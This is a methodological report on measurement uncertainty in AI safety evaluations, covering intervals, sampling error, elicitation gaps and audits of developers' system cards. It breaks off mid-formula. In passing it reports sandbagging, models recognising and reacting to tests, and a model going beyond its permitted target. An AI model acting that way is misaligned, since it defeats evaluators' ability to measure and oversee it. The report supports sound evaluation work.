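# Expressing measurement uncertainty and confidence in AI safety evaluation reports

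## What an evaluation report claims and where it can be wrong

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it tends to behave harmfully when people use it. An evaluation report is any published account of such tests. Most readers want to know how dangerous the model is, so the writers usually summarize the scores in a sentence, such as "the model does not cross the threshold" or "the risk is low."

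A sentence like that depends on measurements, and no measurement is exact. The JCGM, a joint committee of international science and standards bodies, defines measurement uncertainty in its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) as the doubt about the true value that remains after measurement. Physical laboratories have had shared rules for estimating and stating this doubt since 1993, but AI evaluators have only begun to write theirs.

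### Who writes the reports and who reads them

Most evaluation reports come from the model's developer, who typically publishes one alongside a new model and calls it a model card, system card or safety card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, then proposed a reporting checklist for tests of chemical and biological capabilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They complained that many existing reports leave out how the developer ran the tests, what the results were, or how the results affected the judgement about danger.

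Risk reports are newer. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rather than with every release. Each report covers all the models publicly available at the time and some that only Anthropic's staff use. Much of the content overlaps with system cards, but a risk report also has to argue for an overall level of risk by explaining how the models' capabilities, the ways they could lead to harm and the safeguards fit together. Anthropic's experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve it. Outside review is required only in some cases, such as when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests it, or when a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that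 a reader could not judge the conclusions.

Independent evaluators, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), write the rest. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, described the institute's job as checking companies' claims and finding problems that developers might miss. The institute thought the science was too new for anyone to certify a system as safe.

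The readers are just as mixed. Company executives use the results to decide whether to release a model. Regulators read the reports too, and the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now impose transparency duties on developers, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*. Outside reviewers, journalists and the public mostly have only what the developer chose to publish. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments need good documentation to avoid too much caution as well as too little. A report can hold back a useful product by overstating a model's abilities, or lead to the release of a dangerous one by understating them.

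### An invented test

Consider a hypothetical developer that gives a new model 100 tasks, each requiring a dangerous skill. The model solves 62 of them, for a score of 0.62. The developer's policy sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards, at a score of 0.70. The developer must now decide what it can write about whether the model is below the threshold.

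The developer cares about the 0.70 threshold because of what the model might do for somebody who wants to cause harm, and that person will not be working through the developer's task list. The score of 0.62 comes from these 100 tasks, on this occasion, with these prompts and this marking, so it is not enough to settle whether the model is below the threshold for the uses the developer is worried about.

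A developer can also conclude that its tests don't settle whether a model is below or above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Most real thresholds are less clear-cut than the invented developer's 0.70. Anthropic describes its threshold for basic chemical and biological weapons in words, as the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. The company adds that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached that threshold. xAI and Magic come closer to the invented case. According to the overview of company policies by Bengio and colleagues, both tie their thresholds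 to scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. AISI also hoped eventually to define in advance which results would count as above each threshold. The invented developer therefore has an easier job than most real ones, and any doubt that remains in its case will also remain in the harder cases.

### From a score to a capability to a risk

A report that goes from "62 tasks solved" to "the risk is low" makes claims about a score, a capability and a risk. Each claim can be wrong even if the one before it is right.

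To produce a score, the evaluator sets tasks, the model attempts them, and a person, a program or another AI model grades the attempts. With 100 different tasks of the same kind, the model might have solved a few more or a few fewer. Evaluators who report any uncertainty usually report this source of uncertainty, as an interval around the score. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

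This interval depends on what the evaluator means by the score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. The interval for the wider set is larger because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Evaluators may not make clear which accuracy they are estimating.

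Neither interval accounts for grading errors. If an AI grader regularly passes wrong answers, the score rises and the interval shifts up with it, without necessarily widening. ISED describes an AI grader that counts how often a model refuses certain requests and misclassifies the replies, which can skew the results in one direction. It recommends that people spot-check the grading. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that results may be highly sensitive to small differences in how evaluators phrase the prompts and implement the test. An interval calculated from one set of prompts doesn't include that variation.

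Even if the score is exactly right, the claim about capability can be wrong, because solving these tasks may not reflect an ability to do the dangerous activity itself. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars. Companies can count disengagements, the occasions on which the automated driving switches off, with perfect accuracy, but the count does not measure how safely the car drives until somebody has established how the two are related. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises a similar worry about safety benchmarks, where a score may depend on a chain of stand-ins for what the benchmark is meant to measure, with links that its makers have assumed rather than justified.

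An evaluation can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues note that models can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores. In experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than in other contexts, a pattern researchers call sandbagging.

The more common reason for a low score is that the evaluators did not bring out the model's full ability. Trying to bring it out is called elicitation, and it can involve trying better prompts, adding software tools, training the model further on similar tasks, or switching off the safeguards that make it refuse. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the model did in the test and what it could do with more of this work. AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the most that a well-motivated user might get from a model. Ziosi and colleagues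 point out that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have. For the invented developer, the elicitation gap is probably a bigger worry than random variation in the score, because someone intent on misuse may have months to find a better prompt.

The claim about risk needs a different kind of evidence. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and a capability test measures neither. Ziosi and colleagues write that test results "alone cannot express risk". To draw conclusions about risk from test results, evaluators need a risk model, which describes how a capability would lead to harm, including who would use it and what obstacles they would face. A model that scores below 0.70 might pose more risk than one that scores above it, if anyone can download and modify the first while strong safeguards protect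 the second.

Test scores can also miss harms. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may reach the right result in a harmful or dangerous way. A score based only on the result would not show this.

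### The vocabulary of error and doubt

Taylor and Kuyatt (1994), in *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results*, distinguish error from uncertainty. Error is the result minus the true value, so it is unknown because the true value is unknown. Uncertainty is the amount of doubt about the result, which people can estimate. A result can be almost exactly right by luck and still have a large uncertainty.

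If evaluators repeated the same measurement endlessly under the same conditions, the results would scatter around an average. Random error is the difference between one result and that average, and it tends to cancel out as results accumulate. One-directional error, which measurement scientists call systematic error, is the difference between the average and the true value, and repetition does not remove it. Chance in the selection of tasks causes random error. It is part of sampling error, which arises because evaluators test only some tasks and some attempts, and which shrinks as they add more. A lenient grader makes the invented model look more capable than it is, while weak prompts make it look less capable. Both errors are one-directional, so adding more tasks would not remove them.

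Standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. When results follow a bell curve, about two-thirds fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The standard uncertainty of a source of error is its size expressed as a standard deviation. Putting every source on the same scale lets evaluators combine them, including those they cannot measure by repetition and have to estimate from experience or outside information. Taylor and Kuyatt explicitly allow such estimates.

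A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The percentage describes how often the method works, not the chance that one particular interval is right. ISED describes the interval more loosely as the range of scores to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval actually contains the true value. It is easy to confuse with "coverage probability", a laboratory term that IAS, an accreditation body, defines in its glossary *Calibration lab definitions* (2022) as the probability that the true value lies within one specified interval.

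An interval labelled 95% can have far lower coverage if the calculation leaves out a large source of error. Taylor and Kuyatt give an example from the calibration of an end gauge, an object whose length serves as a reference for other measurements. Their table, called an uncertainty budget, lists nine sources of error with the standard uncertainty of each, followed by the combined uncertainty. The scatter of the repeated readings contributes 5.8 nanometres, but the combined figure is 34 nanometres, mostly because of uncertainty about the reference gauge and about temperature differences. A laboratory that reported only the scatter would have understated its uncertainty by a factor of nearly six.

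JCGM warns that such omissions can lead to wrong decisions when someone compares a result with a limit, as the invented developer is about to do with its result of 0.62 and its limit of 0.70.

### Three answers to compare

One approach is to report only the score, such as 0.62 against a threshold of 0.70, and have the developer's specialists explain why they believe the model is below the threshold, or why they are not sure. They can consider things that no formula handles, such as an odd pattern in the model's failures. But their reasoning is hard for an outsider to check, and it gets harder as models approach the threshold. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

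The developer could instead draw up a full uncertainty budget, as the gauge laboratory did, with separate lines for sources of error such as the choice of tasks, the grader and elicitation. A sceptical reader could then dispute one line without rejecting the rest. But some lines would be little better than informed guesses, and the budget would omit any source of error that nobody thought of.

The developer could instead use a fixed vocabulary, as climate scientists and intelligence analysts do. A likelihood term is a word such as "unlikely" that the writers have tied to a stated range of probabilities. Evidence confidence is a separate rating of how good the basis for the judgement is, given as low, medium or high. The report could then give both in one sentence, such as "The model is unlikely to be above the threshold, with low confidence." The developer would still have to get the probability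 behind "unlikely" from an uncertainty budget or from its experts.

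## What published reports now say about their uncertainty

Developers report some dangerous-capability scores with an interval and others without one, then use expert judgement to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. How much they disclose about possible errors varies between companies, and even between tests in the same system card.

### The STREAM checklist

STREAM, the reporting checklist from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 items in six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the evaluators built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's abilities, the model's results, a comparison score (usually from human experts), and the developer's interpretation. Some items are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for AI graders, which leaves 23 to check.

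Under the item on uncertainty, the developer should give a measure of uncertainty and state how many times it ran the evaluation. In the invented test, a developer that published only "0.62" would fail this item but could pass by adding an interval and the number of runs. Other items cover agreement between human graders, any check of an AI grader against people, results under alternative test conditions, and a description of the elicitation.

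McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote this down before testing. Otherwise, a developer can decide what counts as reassuring after seeing its result of 0.62.

STREAM measures only how well developers report their tests, so a developer could earn full marks for a thorough description of a bad test. It also leaves out expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The omission is large because Anthropic's recent judgements about biological weapons depend heavily on red teaming.

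### An audit of three reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of them scored each item separately, then all three met to settle disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were hardly neutral about its value. However, the companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have written them to fit it. These reports were among the most detailed at the time, so the average report would probably have scored lower.

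For each item, Reed and colleagues recorded the best score that any test had earned in any of the reports. On that measure the companies together fully met 8 of the 23 items and partly met another 8. No report met the remaining 7. Individual tests did much worse than this combined score:

| Report | Test | Items at least partly met | Items that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 | 20 |
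| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | The best-documented test | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The best-documented tests | 5 | 19 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Only Google labelled the confidence intervals for its results, but it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two companies reported.

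Reed and colleagues redrew Google's chart of biology and chemistry results to include expert scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google's own chart compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it was already performing at around expert level. Google had the intervals, but they were of little use without expert scores for comparison.

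None of the reports included an example question, full details of the elicitation, or concrete conditions that would show the conclusion to be wrong. The missing elicitation details are probably the most serious omission for anyone estimating the error, because outsiders need them to judge the elicitation gap.

Publishing example questions matters most when a test is private, as with the 33 questions about bioweapons that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4. Readers couldn't tell whether these questions required recall or planning. With so few questions, sampling error alone could move a score near 50% by about 17 percentage points in either direction.

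### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers one model with two levels of safeguards. Mythos has the weaker safeguards, so Anthropic used it to test for dangerous capabilities. The main chemical and biological results look like this:

| Test | Published result | Interval | Tasks and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen | 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable | None stated | Two tasks; attempts not stated |
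| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58; experts averaged 0.221 | 95%, on a chart | Average of "all trials"; number not stated |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | 95% for average scores, on a chart; none stated for the count | Ten pathogens |
| Red teaming by biology experts | Median rating of 2 out of 4 for usefulness | None; the chart shows every rating | One rating per reviewer for each scenario |
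| Planning a defence against a crop disease | Specialist teams scored slightly higher than generalist teams | None stated | Five teams |

Anthropic notes that it described the three automated tests in detail in earlier cards, so readers may find some of the missing numbers there. But someone reading only this card cannot tell whether 0.81 is the average of many attempts or the result of one, which matters because the score is so close to 0.80.

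Anthropic calculated the bootstrap interval on the virology test by repeatedly drawing random samples from its results and recalculating the score each time. The phrase "mean values across all trials" does not specify what Anthropic sampled. If it sampled only the attempts, not the questions, the interval covers only the model's inconsistency between attempts.

If the ten pathogens in the DNA test were a random sample of a larger group, a standard 95% interval around 1 success in 10 would run from about 2% to 40%. If they are simply the ten that Anthropic cares about, that interval isn't relevant, because it estimates the success rate for a larger group. Anthropic is more worried about the test's automatic scoring, which can reject designs that might work and pass designs that would not produce a working virus. The company doubts that the scores are a meaningful guide to whether the designs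 would work, and it plans to drop the test.

The expert ratings have no interval. Two chemists thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, the rating for "No useful information beyond textbooks/simple web search". An interval would probably add little, because no formula can determine which chemist was right. Anthropic plotted each rating separately, so readers can at least see the disagreement, which an average would have hidden. In a test of RNA design, Anthropic could compare the model with a much larger group, the 57 people who had attempted the same challenge.

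For some biology tests, Anthropic also reports the result of each of eight attempts. This is more informative than an average because someone misusing the model could try repeatedly and keep the best result. But eight attempts at one problem are weak evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

The card's most complete statement of uncertainty is for a capability index, which puts the model's general ability at 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The interval extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it, so the evidence rules out a much weaker model more firmly than a much stronger one, which is less useful for safety than the reverse would be. Even a precise estimate of general ability doesn't settle whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

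For some known errors, reports give the direction but not the size. Anthropic ran several tests on an earlier version of the model that it had trained without safeguards, because refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks. Anthropic believes that this "does not significantly impact the conclusions", but doesn't estimate how much it lowered the scores.

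### From scores to a verdict

Anthropic is inconsistent about how confidently it says the model meets its lower threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons. In the executive summary, it judges that the model "has" the capability. A few pages later, it writes that this is "difficult to say with full confidence" and that it has conservatively treated earlier models as having the capability. After the test results, it concludes that the model "may cross" the threshold. The inconsistency has little practical effect because Anthropic applies the stronger safeguards anyway, but someone who reads only the summary will get a firmer claim than the evidence supports.

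Anthropic concludes that the model falls short of the higher threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In the summary, it holds this view "with some uncertainty", but in the main findings it states the conclusion without that qualification. Its reasons are mostly qualitative, such as the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic doesn't derive the conclusion from a table of scores, so readers can't work out how much better the model would have had to be to meet the threshold.

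Anthropic explained the uncertainty in a test of online influence campaigns better. A version of the model without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. But the test was too easy to separate strong models, and it used simulated people instead of real ones, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies even more on words. It divides its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, into numbered claims. One claim is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence, rating such misalignment "unlikely" on two of them and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Several moderately reassuring pieces of evidence can together be strongly reassuring, but only if they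 would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could undermine more than one of the four. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and its critics

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which expert teams used the model on demanding research problems. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the available 16 hours without the model.

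With only 16 participants, a standard 95% interval for the proportion (13 of 16) runs from about 57% to 93%. The bigger problem is that participants were guessing what they could have done without help. A comparison group working without the model would provide better evidence.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the higher biological threshold. But he complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", without telling readers what score would have counted as crossing it. He worries that if each model is only slightly better than the last, this method may miss the one that does cross the threshold.

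He disagrees with Anthropic's verdict on automated AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's September card gave two reasons for ruling out this threshold, one of which was that the company had not seen a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. If doubling is still the test, readers of a report that gave only the 1.9 would not see that METR's range includes it.

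Another gap concerns models that recognise when someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for this. Investigators looked at the model's internal workings during automated tests of its behaviour, and an AI judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. In 43% of the transcripts the score was 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

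As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Readers can use the 43% figure to judge how often the problem might arise, but they would need the size of the effect to adjust any other result in the card.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests that informed each rating from "additional informational assessments". It also puts tests of "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities under separate headings, where Critical is the more dangerous level. This helps readers see which errors could change a rating, since an error in a purely informational test may not matter much.

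OpenAI's ratings are categories. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists both GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High for self-improvement. The labels don't show whether two models on either side of a boundary are almost equally capable or far apart. Once OpenAI has rated a model Critical, doubt about its exact ability matters less, because there is no higher level to rule out. Readers most need to know the uncertainty for biology, where OpenAI has to be confident that the models are below Critical.

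Launch announcements tend to leave out more than system cards do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases alongside these figures. Zero out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, while zero out of 1,000 would put it below about 0.3%. OpenAI also says that the older model ran without its production safeguards, but not whether the new one did. If the new model had its safeguards on, they may account for part of the improvement.

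Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections on elicitation, outside testing, and whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. Another section covers the key assumptions behind Google's assessment of whether people could lose control of the model. Having all this in one place helps readers. Google states one of its headline findings as fact, writing that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Readers have to look outside that sentence to find what counts as significant and how sure Google is.

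### Independent evaluators

Outside evaluators have the same difficulties, with less time and access. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do, but it couldn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

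More attempts at the same 38 tasks would not have solved this. Repeated attempts can show how reliably a model solves a task, but if the model can already solve most of the tasks, they can't show how much harder a task it could solve. The interval around the score might even narrow while the upper limit on the capability remained unknown.

For its next assessment, of Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied on different evidence, mainly information from Anthropic and background trends. The information from Anthropic included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. The 212 scores all came from the model's developer, so any error Anthropic made in all of them would carry over into METR's assessment, despite the number of benchmarks.

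The verdicts also became more tentative. In June, METR thought Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) wrote, "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate that work. METR stated both its doubt and the probability in one sentence, which is more than many developers do, but it did not give a number for "unlikely" there.

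METR wrote the first drafts of the September and November summaries, and Anthropic could then review and edit them. METR approved the final wording and disclosed the arrangement. It's hard to know how much this matters, but small edits could easily change how confident a sentence sounds.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is unusually clear about which model it describes. SecureBio received access on 26 October, tested several versions with different safeguards, and delivered its final report on 13 November. It found "mixed changes" in biological capabilities compared with earlier models, without a distinct jump.

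The safeguard results depended heavily on which version was tested. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. All the versions with full production safeguards also refused every request. A single refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have been close to 0% or exactly 100%, and an interval around either number would not have shown the difference between versions.

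### Why developers rely on judgement

Developers turn to experts partly because models have become too capable for the tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg (2025), reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. It found that public benchmarks were the most common kind and that models quickly reached top scores on them, though the implications for the actual risk were uncertain. Once most models score near the maximum, the remaining differences are of little use for judging which model is more dangerous.

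Suitable experts are also scarce. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns knowledge that only a small number of leading specialists have, so few people can judge whether a model matches them. Three of those judges can differ in their ratings as much as the chemists did.

Developers also have good reasons to keep some details secret. Describing exactly how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone repeat the work, and publishing test questions lets future models train on them. Developers may also have little time between reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July, less than six weeks before the card for Mythos 5.1.

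These are good reasons for using judgement, but they don't justify leaving out the number of attempts, because that number wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. When details are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. Reed and colleagues think a single example question, partly redacted if necessary, would tell readers a great deal without spoiling a private test.

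A developer can also make its judgement easier to check without turning it into a formula. Before testing, it could write down what evidence would change its experts' minds, as STREAM recommends. It could then answer Mowshowitz's question about the higher threshold, even if with a description instead of a score. The developer may still set the wrong conditions, because nobody knows in advance which abilities will matter. But it could revise them in public and explain why, which would still tell readers more than a verdict alone.

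### Missing from the test or from the report

Developers could fix some of these gaps in an afternoon because they already have the information, while other gaps need new research.

| What readers lack | Where it is missing | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts behind the 0.81 and 0.87 for Mythos 5.1 | The report | One more number in the card |
| What the virology interval for Mythos 5.1 covers | The report | A sentence on what Anthropic sampled |
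| Number of cases behind the 0% for GPT-6 Astra | The announcement | One more number beside the percentage |
| An upper limit on the abilities of Mythos 5 | The test | Harder tasks |
| Whether the DNA designs would work | The test | A better way of scoring them |
| Effect of test awareness on Mythos 5.2 | Probably the test | Experiments that change how aware the model is |
| What would have put Mythos 5.2 over the higher biological threshold | Unclear | Publishing the criterion, or setting one |

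An uncertainty budget needs both the figures a developer has not published and those nobody has measured. If a developer has not published the number of attempts, the uncertainty may still be small, and the reader can ask for the figure. If nobody has measured the effect of test awareness, the developer does not know it either, and its verdict should be more cautious.

When a report gives no figure for grading errors, readers often can't tell whether the developer checked the grader and found nothing wrong or never checked it. A developer can remove that doubt with a few words, such as "we did not measure this".

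## Defining the quantity measured and calculating its sampling error

Before the hypothetical developer can put an interval around its score of 0.62, it has to define the measured quantity, which is exactly what the evaluators want the score to estimate. This could be the model's success rate on the 100 tasks in the test or on all tasks of that kind, most of which nobody has written. The score is 0.62 either way, but the interval can easily be twice as wide if the measured quantity covers all tasks of that kind.

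### These tasks or all tasks like them

NIST's names for these are "benchmark accuracy", for the tasks in the test, and "generalized accuracy", for all tasks like them.

Suppose the invented model solves 62 of the 100 tasks every time it tries and never solves the other 38. Running the test again would give 0.62 again, so its benchmark accuracy is certain, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain because a different 100 tasks might have included more or fewer that it can solve.

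Suppose instead that the model has a 62% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Another run might give 0.58 or 0.67, even with the same tasks. New tasks would add no variation, because all tasks are equally hard for the model. Real models fall between these extremes, so the interval for generalized accuracy has to allow for both random variation between attempts and the choice of tasks.

NIST applied the distinction to 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). A common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST found that this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark's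 questions even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference on similar questions.

NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. They then split the variation in the results into variation between questions and variation within each question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin test, the models answered each question more consistently, but their success varied more between questions. An evaluator with extra budget should therefore favor more questions for the penguin test and more attempts per question for the fallacies test.

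Mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods did, but they rely on more assumptions about the data, and an evaluator can check only some of them.

A safety report usually needs generalized accuracy, but published error bars don't always describe it. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticizes a label in recent Anthropic results, "bootstrap sampling within problems", for not making clear what Anthropic computed. Like the virology interval for Mythos 5.1, these error bars may leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions and describe only benchmark accuracy.

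### The standard error of one score

The formulas for sampling error come from standard survey and experimental statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought them together for language-model tests. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the test questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" and aims to estimate the model's average score across that whole population. NIST later called this average generalized accuracy.

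The standard error is the standard deviation that the score would have if the evaluators could repeat the whole exercise many times with fresh questions. It is the standard uncertainty due to sampling. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, with one attempt at each, the formula is:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard uncertainty of a solve rate is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. If a hypothetical model attempted each of 100 unrelated tasks once and solved 62, the standard uncertainty of its solve rate would be √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or 0.049. If the tasks allowed partial credit, the developer would replace p(1 − p) with the variance of the task scores.

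For a 95% interval, Miller adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.52 to 0.72 here. The interval contains the threshold of 0.70 even before the developer allows for variation from prompts or graders. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the developer would need 400 tasks to halve it.

Some charts use error bars that extend only one standard error on each side. Arawjo points out that such a bar has about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, while many readers treat it as close to certain. For the invented test, the bar would run from 0.57 to 0.67 and appear to rule out 0.70.

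### Several attempts at each task

Evaluators often run each task several times. How much this helps depends on where the variation comes from. With K attempts per task, the standard error for generalized accuracy becomes:

SE = √( (B + W/K) / n )

B is the variance in success rate between tasks, which is large when the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Increasing the number of attempts per task, K, reduces W/K but doesn't change B. For benchmark accuracy, the tasks are fixed, so B doesn't contribute to the sampling error, and the standard error over n tasks is √( W / (nK) ).

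Miller considers a hypothetical test in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance within questions (W) is then twice the variance between them (B), so two attempts per question reduce the variance of the mean score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

The gain was much smaller on a real benchmark. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five attempts for each. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repetition had little inconsistency to average out. Even unlimited attempts would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model in the main comparison. They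 used a setting that makes answers less random than in many other tests, so repetition may help more elsewhere. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek note that repeated evaluations often vary more than coin-toss statistics predict, especially for agents.

The invented developer ran each task once, so it cannot separate B from W. Suppose, though, that three-quarters of the variance lay between tasks, close to the median that Zhou and colleagues found, and that the score stayed at 0.62 however many attempts the developer made. The invented test would then have these standard uncertainties:

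| Attempts per task | For all tasks like these | For these 100 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.011 |
| Unlimited | 0.042 | 0 |

If a developer runs each of 100 tasks five times and treats the attempts as 500 separate results, the basic formula gives a standard error of 0.022. This is half the correct figure for performance on all tasks like these, but twice the correct figure for performance on these 100 alone. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about this size in their own data. They also ranked the models, and after correcting the intervals they could not reliably distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking.

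Repetition can still be good value when tasks are expensive to create. On Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, extra attempts became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt. Dangerous-capability tasks often need a specialist to write and check them, so they probably cost well over that threshold. Two or three attempts per task are also enough for a rough estimate of B and W, and if a report gives both, readers can calculate whichever interval they need.

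### Tasks that come in groups

The basic formula assumes that success on one task reveals nothing about success on another. That fails when several tasks share a text, a piece of software or a simulated network, because a model that understands the shared material tends to do well on all of them. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that arrive in groups:

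SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

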